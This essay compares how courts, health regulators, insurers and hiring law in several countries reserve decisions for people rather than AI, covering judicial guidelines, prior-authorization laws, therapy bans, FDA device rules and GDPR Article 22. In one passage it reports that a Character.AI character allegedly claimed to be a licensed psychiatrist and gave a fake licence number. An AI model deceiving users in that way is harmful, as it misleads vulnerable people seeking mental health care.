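In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added a policy on how it adopts AI. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the approach as "cautious but positive". According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement prohibits AI from deciding outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have no web access.

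The English judiciary has also been piloting AI for transcription, redaction, document analysis and chronologies. A chronology can come close to a finding of fact, because a dispute over who knew what and when may depend mostly on the order of events. The pilots measure how reliable the outputs are and how much checking they need, which few other courts appear to have done before writing their rules.

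The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, has moved further toward encouraging AI use. Its first guidelines, in 2024, aimed mainly to raise awareness of the risks but also invited judges to explore safe uses. The second edition, released in October 2026, encourages judges to use AI to support the administration of justice (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

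Judges on Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal are federally appointed, so both the Council's guidelines and the Quebec courts' guidelines apply to them. The two sets don't clearly conflict, but the Council encourages judges to adopt AI where appropriate, while the Quebec courts advise them to refrain from using it when in doubt.

The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 permits judges and staff to experiment with AI. It cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and leaves individual courts to write their own policies. In October 2025, New York's state courts adopted an interim policy that limits judges and staff to approved tools and requires them to take training.

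### Why courts reserve these decisions

The Quebec courts give the fullest reasons. They describe judging as an "intrinsically human function" that involves deliberation, respect for dignity and moral responsibility. They write that generative AI has "neither judgment nor conscience" and is accountable to no one. Most of these reasons would still apply to software that made no errors. The courts also say that AI cannot understand the human, social and legal context of a case. That claim about ability gets harder to defend as models improve, and the guidelines would be stronger without it.

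The Gujarat policy cites the constitutional right to a fair hearing and lists several dangers, including invented citations, bias, breaches of confidentiality and the erosion of judicial independence. Better or more secure software could fix most of these, but not the erosion of judicial independence, which matters more in court than in an insurance company or a hospital.

Judges are supposed to decide without pressure from the government or anyone else. If a ministry chooses the software that summarizes their cases, it can influence rulings without speaking to the judges, even if it doesn't intend to. For example, a tool that tends to put the prosecution's account first could shift many verdicts slightly.

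The *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) collects answers from judges in 39 countries for the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe. According to Albania's answer, from early 2026, the country's courts used no AI, but the prime minister had offered to supply "AI legal assistants" within about a year if the judges asked for them. State agencies or contractors would design and run any such system. According to the answer, judges' independence would still be protected because they would make the final decisions. But having the final decision protects a judge only from software that decides for her, not from software that selects what she sees.

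In a Spanish judges' bulletin, Piñeiro Vilas proposes widening the classical idea of judicial independence to include "cognitive independence", a judge's real ability to form her own view (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026, *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*). Her proposal would make a judge's dependence on a summary a constitutional concern even when the summary is accurate. Courts would find it awkward to apply consistently, since some judges already depend heavily on their clerks.

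### Thirty-nine countries and one opinion

European courts are at very different stages in regulating judges' use of AI. Albania told the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) that it had no specific rules and relied on ordinary discipline, so a judge who blindly followed a bad AI suggestion would answer for the error as if it were her own.

Several web links in the footnotes to Albania's answer carry a tag indicating that they came from ChatGPT, so whoever prepared the answer probably used the chatbot for some of the research. That isn't improper, but it shows how AI can enter a court system's paperwork before the system has any official AI.

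Since January 2026, Spain's General Council of the Judiciary has allowed AI only as a support tool under "real, conscious, and effective human control", according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. AI systems may not make judicial decisions, evaluate evidence or apply the law "on their own". That wording leaves room for a judge to do any of these things with AI's help.

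According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice*, Italy's judicial council updated its guidelines after the justice ministry tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The council now lets Copilot access court documents, provided the problems the council identified are fixed. Cyprus's two highest courts issued a guide for judges in October 2026, according to ΚΥΠΕ's *Να είναι συμβατή με ορθή απονομή δικαιοσύνης η χρήση ΤΝ προβλέπει Οδηγός* (2026).

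Not all court automation involves AI. Members of the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), another Council of Europe body, discussed the difference at a round table in 2026. According to CEPEJ's *Which part of judicial activity must remain irreducibly human?*, traditional automation follows rules people set in advance, while AI produces probabilistic estimates that need closer monitoring. A program that adds statutory interest to a debt, for example, applies a rule set by a legislature, so reserving that kind of task for a judge would mostly waste her time.

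The Council of Europe is also trying to set a common standard. Its Committee of Ministers asked the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) for *Opinion No. 29*, on AI in judicial decision making. A working group met in June 2026 to finalize the draft, and the CCJE planned to adopt it at its plenary on November 23–25 (CCJE, 2026). On November 30, *Ce se întâmplă dacă judecătorul îți soluționează dosarul cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* (Pușcaș, 2026) reported new Council of Europe standards for judges who use AI. The date and subject fit Opinion No. 29, so the CCJE very probably adopted it on schedule.

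The standards that Pușcaș describes sort uses of AI into three categories and rate drafting judgments and their reasons as high-risk, which is stricter than the rating from the American National Center for State Courts. Under the standards, only judicial authorities should be able to approve AI tools, which would address the worry about ministries, and judges should be free to refuse to use the tools. Judges who use unauthorized tools or misuse authorized ones could be disciplined. The CCJE is an advisory body, so each country decides whether to put its opinions into effect.

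### Where drafting becomes reasoning

Most of these rules depend on a line between helping with a judgment and making it. The permitted uses closest to the line show how thin it is:

| Rules | What the judge must do | A permitted use close to the line |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Reason, weigh arguments, decide bail and sentence | Asking AI to outline the judgment |
| Quebec | Assess credibility and disputed facts, formulate reasons | Having AI rephrase the judge's own text |
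| Philippines | Base the decision on more than AI output | Treating AI output as one basis among several |
| England and Wales | Read the documents, assess evidence, exercise discretion | Having AI summarize the documents |
| Wisconsin, after *Loomis* | Find independent support for the sentence | Citing a risk score alongside other factors |

Quebec draws the clearest line, since the judge must write something before AI can revise it. Rephrasing can still change the substance. An appeal court could treat "the witness was not fully consistent" very differently from "the witness was unreliable", even though an editor might see them as two versions of one sentence.

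Outlines and first drafts cause more trouble, because a judge who starts from a fluent draft has to find reasons to disagree with it. Her signature is then weaker evidence that she reached the decision herself, even if she reads every line. Montalbán Losada, also writing in the Spanish bulletin, warns that judges can slip from getting help to delegating their judgment without anyone noticing. He wants to preserve the judge's intellectual authorship of the decision.

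A Spanish disciplinary case shows that the matter is unsettled. A judge drafted a ruling with ChatGPT and forgot to delete his questions from the text. The official in charge of the proceedings proposed a fifteen-day suspension and a fine of 501 euros, but prosecutors wanted the case dismissed because they saw no disciplinary offense. The council's disciplinary commission had not yet decided when apd.cat reported the dispute. There would probably have been no case if the judge had deleted his questions, because a finished judgment rarely shows who or what wrote the first draft.

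Courts could instead require a judge to record the outcome and her main reasons, even in a few lines, before asking AI for a draft. The record would show what she thought before the draft could influence her, and a reviewer could compare it with the final judgment. The rule wouldn't help if AI had already selected the evidence she read, so it would work best alongside the English duty to read the documents.

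Defenders of AI drafting can reasonably reply that clerks have written drafts for generations. The Canadian Judicial Council relies on this comparison to conclude that an individual judge's use of AI, like her use of a law clerk, will not typically require disclosure. English judges also have no general duty to describe their preparatory work.

The comparison is fair for a single case, where a good model may well write a better draft than a tired clerk. It is less convincing across a whole court system, where hundreds of judges may use the same model and pick up the same slant. Mach reports that the Council does expect courts, as institutions, to be open about which tools they use and how they evaluated them. Such openness suits this risk better than disclosure in each judgment would, because a slant shared across many cases can't be seen in one judgment.

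### What judges do in practice

Heavy caseloads give judges a strong reason to use AI wherever the rules allow it. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, moved from a domestic violence court to a civil court in 2025. He told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he accepted the move only because he was willing to explore AI. He described the work as absurd in volume and enormously repetitive. He and his staff use AI routinely, and he insists that this is "not blind delegation" because they check everything.

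Only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically disclose when they use AI, according to National Council of Justice data reported by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Brazil's rules let judges choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision, so not disclosing it is probably lawful in most cases. As a result, a losing party usually can't find out whether AI drafted the reasons.

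Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. Of these, 69 (61.6%) used some AI tool in their judicial work, but only 6 (5.4%) used one daily.

The 61.6% has a margin of sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty comes from the 390 judges who didn't answer. If none of them used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but it isn't obvious whether 61.6% is too high or too low. Judges who are curious about AI may have been more willing to reply, while those who use it against their court's advice had a reason not to. "Some AI tool" can also cover anything from an occasional search to regular help with drafts.

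The survey also covered AI policies in judges' chambers, the small offices where judges work with their clerks. Some judges permitted or encouraged AI, others discouraged or prohibited it, and many had no official policy. Two people with similar cases in the same courthouse may therefore come before judges with different AI policies, and neither person is likely to know what their judge's policy is.

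## Which decisions does medicine keep for clinicians?

Medicine has no rule on AI as general as those of courts, which usually cover every kind of case. In the United States, insurers can often use software to approve an operation but not to refuse one, and in some states therapists can use it to write up a session but not to talk to the client. But since 2018, doctors have been able to use a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images.

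State legislatures wrote the rules for insurers and therapists, mostly through their powers over insurance and professional licenses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, controls which diagnostic software can go on the market. Cancer screening has separate rules on how many people must read each image.

### Refusing to pay for care

California's 2024 law treats an insurer's software much like an employee without a clinical license. Under AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), such an employee may approve a treatment but may not refuse or reduce it on medical grounds. The law also bans refusals by software.

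Automated approvals are probably lawful in California, although one sentence in the state's law reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval is arguably such a determination. That sentence refers back to the clause on refusals, and according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an amendment removed a requirement that a clinician give final approval to all decisions involving AI. Washington State's law expressly allows automated approvals.

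In Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), Tina Orwall, the senator who sponsored Washington's law, makes a moral argument that only physicians should be able to refuse care, because they have "taken an oath to do no harm" and AI systems can't take one. The oath doesn't explain the law very well, since the law also lets other licensed health professionals refuse care, and the doctors who refused claims in bulk for the insurer Cigna had presumably taken an oath too.

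Who a mistake harms explains more. Wrong approvals mostly cost the insurer money, so it already has reason to find them and fix the software that makes them. It has less reason to look for wrong refusals, which save it money unless the patient appeals. A rule that slows refusals therefore works against the insurer's financial interest. Slowing approvals would mostly duplicate checks the insurer already has reason to make, and patients would wait longer.

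*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes several similar laws that other states passed in 2026. Georgia's law lets AI take part in decisions but requires a licensed provider to review and approve every refusal. Indiana's applies a similar rule to downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. AI may not be the sole basis for downcoding unless a health professional reviews the patient's record. Indiana also bars doctors and hospitals from submitting AI-prepared claims that no person has reviewed, which protects insurers from inflated bills.

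State insurance regulators enforce these laws. California's regulator may inspect the software and must check compliance during its periodic on-site surveys of health plans. In Washington, insurers must report each year what percentage of their refusals involved AI. Maryland requires quarterly reports and lets its commissioner investigate a sharp rise in refusals. Regulators can use such figures to spot a sudden change at one insurer, but not to determine whether the refusals were right.

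People on low incomes may wait longest for this protection. California's AI provisions apply to managed care plans in Medi-Cal, the state's program for low-income residents, only if the state gets any federal approvals it needs and federal funding isn't put at risk. The Washington State Legislature declared in its 2026 law that low-income patients with public insurance "deserve the same patient protections", but it put off extending the law to the managed care organizations that cover them.

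Doctors' associations pushed for these rules. The California Medical Association sponsored the 2024 law, and in *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) it called AI an important tool that should not be "the final say". The Washington State Medical Association (WSMA) helped develop Washington's law. According to WSMA (2026), the ban on refusals by AI alone matches a policy of its House of Delegates, which sets the association's positions.

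These policies limit insurers' use of AI but not doctors'. Doctors also have a stake in insurers' decisions, because they lose time and often income when an insurer refuses a request. That may help explain why the associations concentrated on those decisions, though it doesn't make the policies wrong.

### Medicare's experiment with private reviewers

The federal government set the same limit in a program with very different incentives. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for older Americans' care directly, has rarely required doctors to get permission before a procedure. On January 1, 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI to review requests for permission to perform more than a dozen procedures, including knee arthroscopy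 for arthritis and the implanting of electrical nerve stimulators.

In the WISeR pilot, run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, which the program calls a "non-affirmation". Software can approve a request on its own, and CMS aims for such "auto-approvals" wherever possible, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A doctor can also treat the patient without requesting approval first, but a clinician then reviews every such claim before Medicare pays it, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*.

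It is less clear here than in ordinary insurance that wrong refusals do more harm than wrong approvals. CMS chose these procedures partly because they can hurt patients who don't need them, and a wrong automatic approval could expose a patient to the dangers it lists, which include pain, bleeding and infection. CMS also made wrong refusals less dangerous by excluding emergencies, inpatient-only services and anything that would be risky to delay. Both choices weaken the usual case for reserving only refusals for clinicians.

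The companies also earn a share of the spending they avert, so each refusal that stands can bring them money. CMS lists human review as a safeguard against wrongful refusals, but the reviewing clinician works for the company that profits from them. Some other safeguards address this financial incentive more directly. CMS audits decisions and reduces payments for inaccurate ones, and a company loses its payment for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal.

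None of this stops a company from being slow. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes CMS letters showing that in February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, when the limit was three days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, some procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. The letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care, and the contractor said it had since resolved most of the causes. But while a patient is still waiting, there is no refusal for a clinician to review. California's statute at least mentions delay as well as denial.

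Hanson quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, despite the requirement for human review. In its May 2026 decision, *B-337994*, GAO also concluded that the notice was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal. A stopgap spending law keeps the program running until December 11, 2026, when Congress will have another chance to cut off its funding.

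### Treating a client in therapy

Illinois reserved conversation as well as decisions for clinicians. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it to prepare therapy notes, analyze anonymized data or find outside services. The client must agree in writing before AI records or transcribes a session. The therapist remains fully responsible for the AI's output.

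A therapist may not allow AI to do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

These limits differ in strength. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist approves it, which is an ordinary final-decision rule. It may not hold a therapeutic conversation, even if the therapist reads every word before the client does. The ban on detecting emotions goes further because it seems to rule out some decision support. A therapist probably couldn't use a program that warned her that a client sounded suicidal, even though she would still make every decision.

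The act gives its purpose as protecting people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Representative Syed, quoted by the Illinois House Democrats, added that good care requires "a very human skillset" and that companies were using unlicensed or non-human providers to cut costs. These are different arguments. If the problem is that nobody has checked the software's qualifications, the state could test the software and license it. If therapy needs a human being, no test would be enough. (Studies of therapy chatbots bear on the first argument more than the second.)

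According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created a new class of licensed AI provider, with tiers for different degrees of autonomy, but both legislatures adjourned without passing them. Silverboard and colleagues report that Delaware's 2026 law, by contrast, bars any nonhuman entity from holding a license as a nurse, physician or physician assistant.

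Illinois's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the therapy act and can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the limits on how professionals use AI don't apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the definition would also stop psychiatrists from providing therapy, which legislators almost certainly didn't intend.

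The most important uncertainty is whether the act covers general-purpose chatbots. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI, but many people discuss their depression with chatbots that nobody markets as therapists. A chatbot's maker could argue that it offers no therapy, while the state could point to the act's broad definition, which covers any service provided to "improve" someone's mental health. If the maker is right, the act would let people in distress confide in an unsupervised chatbot while barring their therapists from offering them a supervised one.

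*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the states that had done so by November 2026, but their laws differ considerably. Colorado's and Maine's laws closely follow Illinois's, and Colorado also bars insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system performs. Tennessee's law, as Silverboard and colleagues describe it, prohibits advertising or presenting AI as qualified to act as a licensed mental health professional, so a chatbot that made no such claim could apparently still operate there.

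California's governor vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). Pennsylvania is using an older law, its Medical Practice Act, to sue the maker of Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. The suit, filed in May 2026, followed an incident in which one character allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up license number. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could act against some chatbots without passing new laws.

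### Diagnosing a disease

The FDA allows AI tools to make diagnoses, but it requires more evidence from the maker when a doctor can't check much of the tool's work.

In 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, a change that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. Software has to meet four criteria to escape regulation as a device:

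1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals or certain patterns of data.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

The wording of the fourth criterion comes from Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). If a program suggests an antibiotic and shows the lab result and treatment guideline behind the suggestion, a doctor can check the basis for it, so the program may qualify. A program that gave only an unexplained risk score probably wouldn't. Tools for patients are also generally devices, according to the CITI Program, a research training provider, because patients act on the software's output without a professional in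 between.

The doctor's review therefore replaces some of the FDA's own. That is sensible if doctors review the basis of a recommendation, but the criterion requires only that the software be meant to let them do so. A maker can supply a full explanation that busy doctors never open. The rule also applies to products, so software doesn't become a device because a doctor follows its recommendation without thinking.

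The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced that version on January 29. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the January 6 text doesn't mention AI specifically. Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental and notes that the four statutory criteria are the same. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the agency didn't seek public comment first. Both could be right, since an agency can interpret the same criteria more or less generously.

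Software that fails the criteria can still go on sale if the FDA authorizes it as a device. In 2018 the agency authorized IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Muoio reports in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* that it was the first AI system the agency had authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation.

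A staff member photographs the patient's eyes and uploads the images. Within minutes the software returns one of two results, according to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018): either it has detected more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or the result is negative and she should return in a year. The FDA reviewed the system through its De Novo route, for new kinds of device that pose a low to moderate risk.

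The evidence came from a trial that compared the software's results with those of expert image readers. According to the University of Iowa (2018), the experts diagnosed 852 participants, and the software produced a result for 819 of them. The experts found 621 people free of the disease, and the software agreed in 556 cases, or 90%. According to The Hospitalist, the software detected the disease in 87.4% of the people who had it. If the 621 were all among the 819, then 198 people had the disease, and the software missed about 25 of them and wrongly referred 65 people without it.

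The 25 people IDx-DR missed would have gone home for a year without treatment. Insurance laws forbid software to make the decision that leaves a patient without care, but IDx-DR is allowed to do so many times a day. The difference is that its maker had to measure how often this would happen. Some patients may also be better off with a negative result than with no eye test at all, but the trial compared the software with experts, so it can't show how many would otherwise have gone untested.

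The FDA authorized a narrow task. IDx-DR screens adults with diabetes for a single disease and doesn't choose a treatment. In 2026 the agency allowed software to go a step further. Manatt Health reports that UpDoc, a health technology company, announced FDA clearance in June for a product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The patient's clinician sets limits within which the software may change a dose, so a person makes one decision in advance and the software makes the later ones. (Utah has separately been testing AI for routine prescription renewals.)

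### Reading an image

Britain's national breast cancer screening program and many others in Europe have long had two trained readers examine each mammogram, with further review if they disagree. In the United States, federal quality rules require only one qualified physician to interpret each mammogram. The FDA, which oversees the certification of mammography facilities, enforces those rules. Programs that use two readers set their own standards and use quality assurance to check that they are met.

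Screening programs adopted the two-reader rule well before modern AI, mainly as a check on human error. If each reader missed 20% of cancers and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4%. The real benefit is smaller because a faint tumor is hard for everyone to see, but a second reader still catches some cancers that the first one missed.

Having two readers also makes AI easier to introduce. A screening program can replace one reader with software and still have a person look at every image. Several screening trials have tested this arrangement. In the United States, the same change would remove the only reader. Software might make a better second reader than an equally accurate person if it tends to miss different cancers from the first reader.

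Rules on how many people must read an image still allow software to sort images by urgency or mark suspicious areas, as long as the required people read them. For example, the FDA authorized a system from Viz.AI that highlights brain scans with possible signs of stroke. The system can change which patient a doctor sees first, but it doesn't interpret the scans for her. Because software like this analyzes images, a good explanation of its output doesn't exempt it from device regulation.

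### Four acts, four criteria

| Act | What a clinician must do | What software may do | Main basis for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing coverage | Review and decide refusals on medical grounds | Usually approve requests on its own | Who suffers from a wrong decision |
| Therapy in Illinois | Conduct the therapy and approve treatment plans | Handle administration and prepare notes | The provider's license and, for some legislators, human contact |
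| Diagnosis under FDA rules | Nothing, if the FDA has authorized the software to work alone | Perform the authorized task | Evidence and the doctor's ability to check |
| Reading mammograms | Read every image, once or twice | Sort and mark images | Readers' qualifications and the errors people make |

Only the FDA has a regular procedure for changing which decisions it reserves for clinicians as software improves. A company that proves its software can detect a disease may be able to sell it for use without a doctor's interpretation. In California, an insurer would still need a clinician for every refusal even if its software made no mistakes. That could be reasonable, since patients may trust an insurer's test of its own software less than a trial that a regulator has examined. But the insurance laws allow insurers no exception, even with independent evidence.

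The criteria conflict when one product falls under two sets of rules, as Vermont's legislature found with software that the FDA regulates as a device for treating mental illness. The original proposal, summarized in the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), would have prohibited offering mental health services that use AI "in whole or in part". According to Manatt Health, the law that passed in 2026 lets professionals use AI tools if they review and approve the services, and the permitted tools include medical device software that a mental health professional prescribes or recommends. Illinois's act has no exception for such devices, so a therapist there may not let an AI program treat a client through conversation, even if the FDA has authorized it for that purpose.

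## Which decisions must people make in hiring?

Employers decide how to advertise a vacancy, which applicants to screen out, interview and hire, and later whom to promote or dismiss. Few laws reserve any of these decisions for people the way California reserves insurance refusals for clinicians. Most instead impose extra duties when no person takes part in a decision or when software heavily influences it. An employer can accept those duties or avoid them by involving a person, so it matters a great deal how much that person has to do.

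The EU's 2024 directive on platform work is unusual in requiring a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform, such as a food courier. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. The directive doesn't give office workers this guarantee, and they have to rely mainly on data protection law.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

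Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions about people. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), broke it down in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a dispute over credit scores. The article applies only if three conditions all hold:

1. Someone or something has made a "decision" about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
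3. It has legal effects on the person or affects her "similarly significantly".

An automatic rejection of a job application almost certainly meets all three conditions. The regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. An automatic email asking an applicant for a missing certificate probably doesn't meet the third, at least if she can still send the certificate.

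Each stage of hiring can produce its own decision. If software rejects an applicant during screening, it doesn't help her that a person would have interviewed her later.

Article 22 of the GDPR describes a "right not to be subject" to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Countries had disagreed about how to read similar wording in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, but the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an employer can break the rule even if no applicant complains.

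The prohibition has three exceptions. An employer may automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers will find the contract exception the most tempting. A company with 20,000 applications for 50 jobs can argue that it couldn't hire anyone without automatic screening, but it could also employ more recruiters, so screening automatically may save money without being necessary. Consent is also doubtful, because an applicant who fears she won't get the job if she refuses isn't choosing freely.

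An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant get a person to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

The article requires a person to take part unless an exception applies, but it doesn't identify any judgment that only a person can make. That person could be judging an applicant's character or just checking a form.

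### When a score is the decision

The credit case concerned an obvious way to avoid Article 22, in which one company produces the score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights. SCHUFA also argued that only its customers made decisions.

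The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe people in OQ's position no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the test as whether SCHUFA's customers give the score "a determining role". The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

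A company that scores job applicants for employers is in a similar position to SCHUFA. If recruiters nearly always reject people with low scores, the score may count as the decision, even if a recruiter issues the rejection. But the gap in protection may be smaller in hiring, because employers often choose the weights themselves and so can explain at least part of the result.

The ruling is hard to apply to new cases. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU did not specify what percentage of refusals would be enough. The same vendor's score could therefore count as a decision at a bank but only as a recommendation at a hospital, and the vendor may not know how closely either customer follows it.

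A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that recruiters are deferring to the software. If a job requires a nursing license and the software gives low scores to people without one, a careful recruiter will reject nearly all of them too. A regulator has to look at how recruiters work to tell whether they are deferring.

### What British employers were doing

For *Recruitment rewired*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought they were using software to support decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, without the safeguards the law requires.

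The employers typically used "fit" scores, which software calculates from applications and skills tests using weights the recruiter sets. They told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went forward. But they couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people near the bottom.

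In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO illustrates the problem with a manager who sees each applicant's answers and a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The greens get a human decision, but the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked to make each one.

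In hiring, people study the applicants likely to succeed and software rejects the rest, whereas American insurance laws reserve refusals for people. Employers divide the work this way because a bad hire is expensive, while wrongly rejecting a good applicant costs them little if another good one is available. The rejected applicant bears most of the loss and is the least likely to have had a person read her answers.

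The ICO considers human involvement meaningful if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect, has the authority, discretion and competence to change it, and actually considers whether the output was appropriate. Its example of good practice is a recruiter who reviews every score and profile, weighs them against other evidence such as CVs, and decides on each applicant. Helping to design the scoring model doesn't count, because that work happens long before anyone applies.

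The employers the ICO studied volunteered, and the ICO didn't audit them, so its findings can't show how common the problem is across the country. Employers that were worried about their practices had reason not to volunteer, so the problem could be worse than the ICO found. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

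The ICO says employers can comply either by having a person meaningfully involved in the decision about every applicant or by accepting that the decision is automated and providing the safeguards. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, UK law largely prohibited such automated decisions until February 5, 2026, but now generally permits them with safeguards and a right to challenge the result.

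Many large employers will probably prefer to automate openly, because reading 5,000 applications for three minutes each takes 250 hours, and they bought the software to avoid that work. Applicants might not lose much. Someone who knows that software rejected her and can get a person to look again may be better off than someone whose application a manager glanced at for two seconds. But that depends on the employer telling her, and the ICO found that employers needed to improve how they inform applicants about automation.

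### The EU AI Act

The GDPR gives employers a reason to involve a person when software evaluates applicants. The EU's AI Act largely removes that incentive, because its rules can apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. The act classifies AI for recruitment and for managing workers as "high-risk", a category it permits under certain conditions. *Employment*, the European Commission's page of worked examples, includes software that ranks applicants for recruiters who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. That software is high-risk because its ranking is still a primary input to the decision.

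More of the Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| What the software does | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores answers to decide who gets an interview | Yes | It performs the core evaluation |
| Flags "high risk" applicants in background checks | Yes | It heavily influences who advances |
| Targets job advertisements at particular users | Yes | It affects who learns of a vacancy |
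| Confirms a professional license in an official register | No | It makes a narrow factual check |
| Organizes CVs in a searchable database | No | It has no material effect on selection |
| Schedules interviews | No | It handles only logistics |

The database is the least convincing example of an exempt system. A recruiter who searches 3,000 CVs will probably read only the first page or two of results. If the search tool puts the best matches first, it is ranking applicants, and the Commission treats ranking as high-risk.

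According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell applicants when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

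These provisions require someone to be able to override the software, but not to decide each case. An employer could arguably comply by putting a person on the loop, who watches rejections go out and reverses any that look wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those rejections. The act is much stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the act contains nothing similar for hiring.

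The Commission's examples also cover dismissal. In one, an online tutoring platform suspends a self-employed tutor for a month if her score stays below 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks, and closes her account permanently if the low ratings persist. The Commission counts this as ending a working relationship, which makes the system high-risk but not illegal under the AI Act. The platform work directive should fill that gap by requiring a person to decide on the suspension and the closure.

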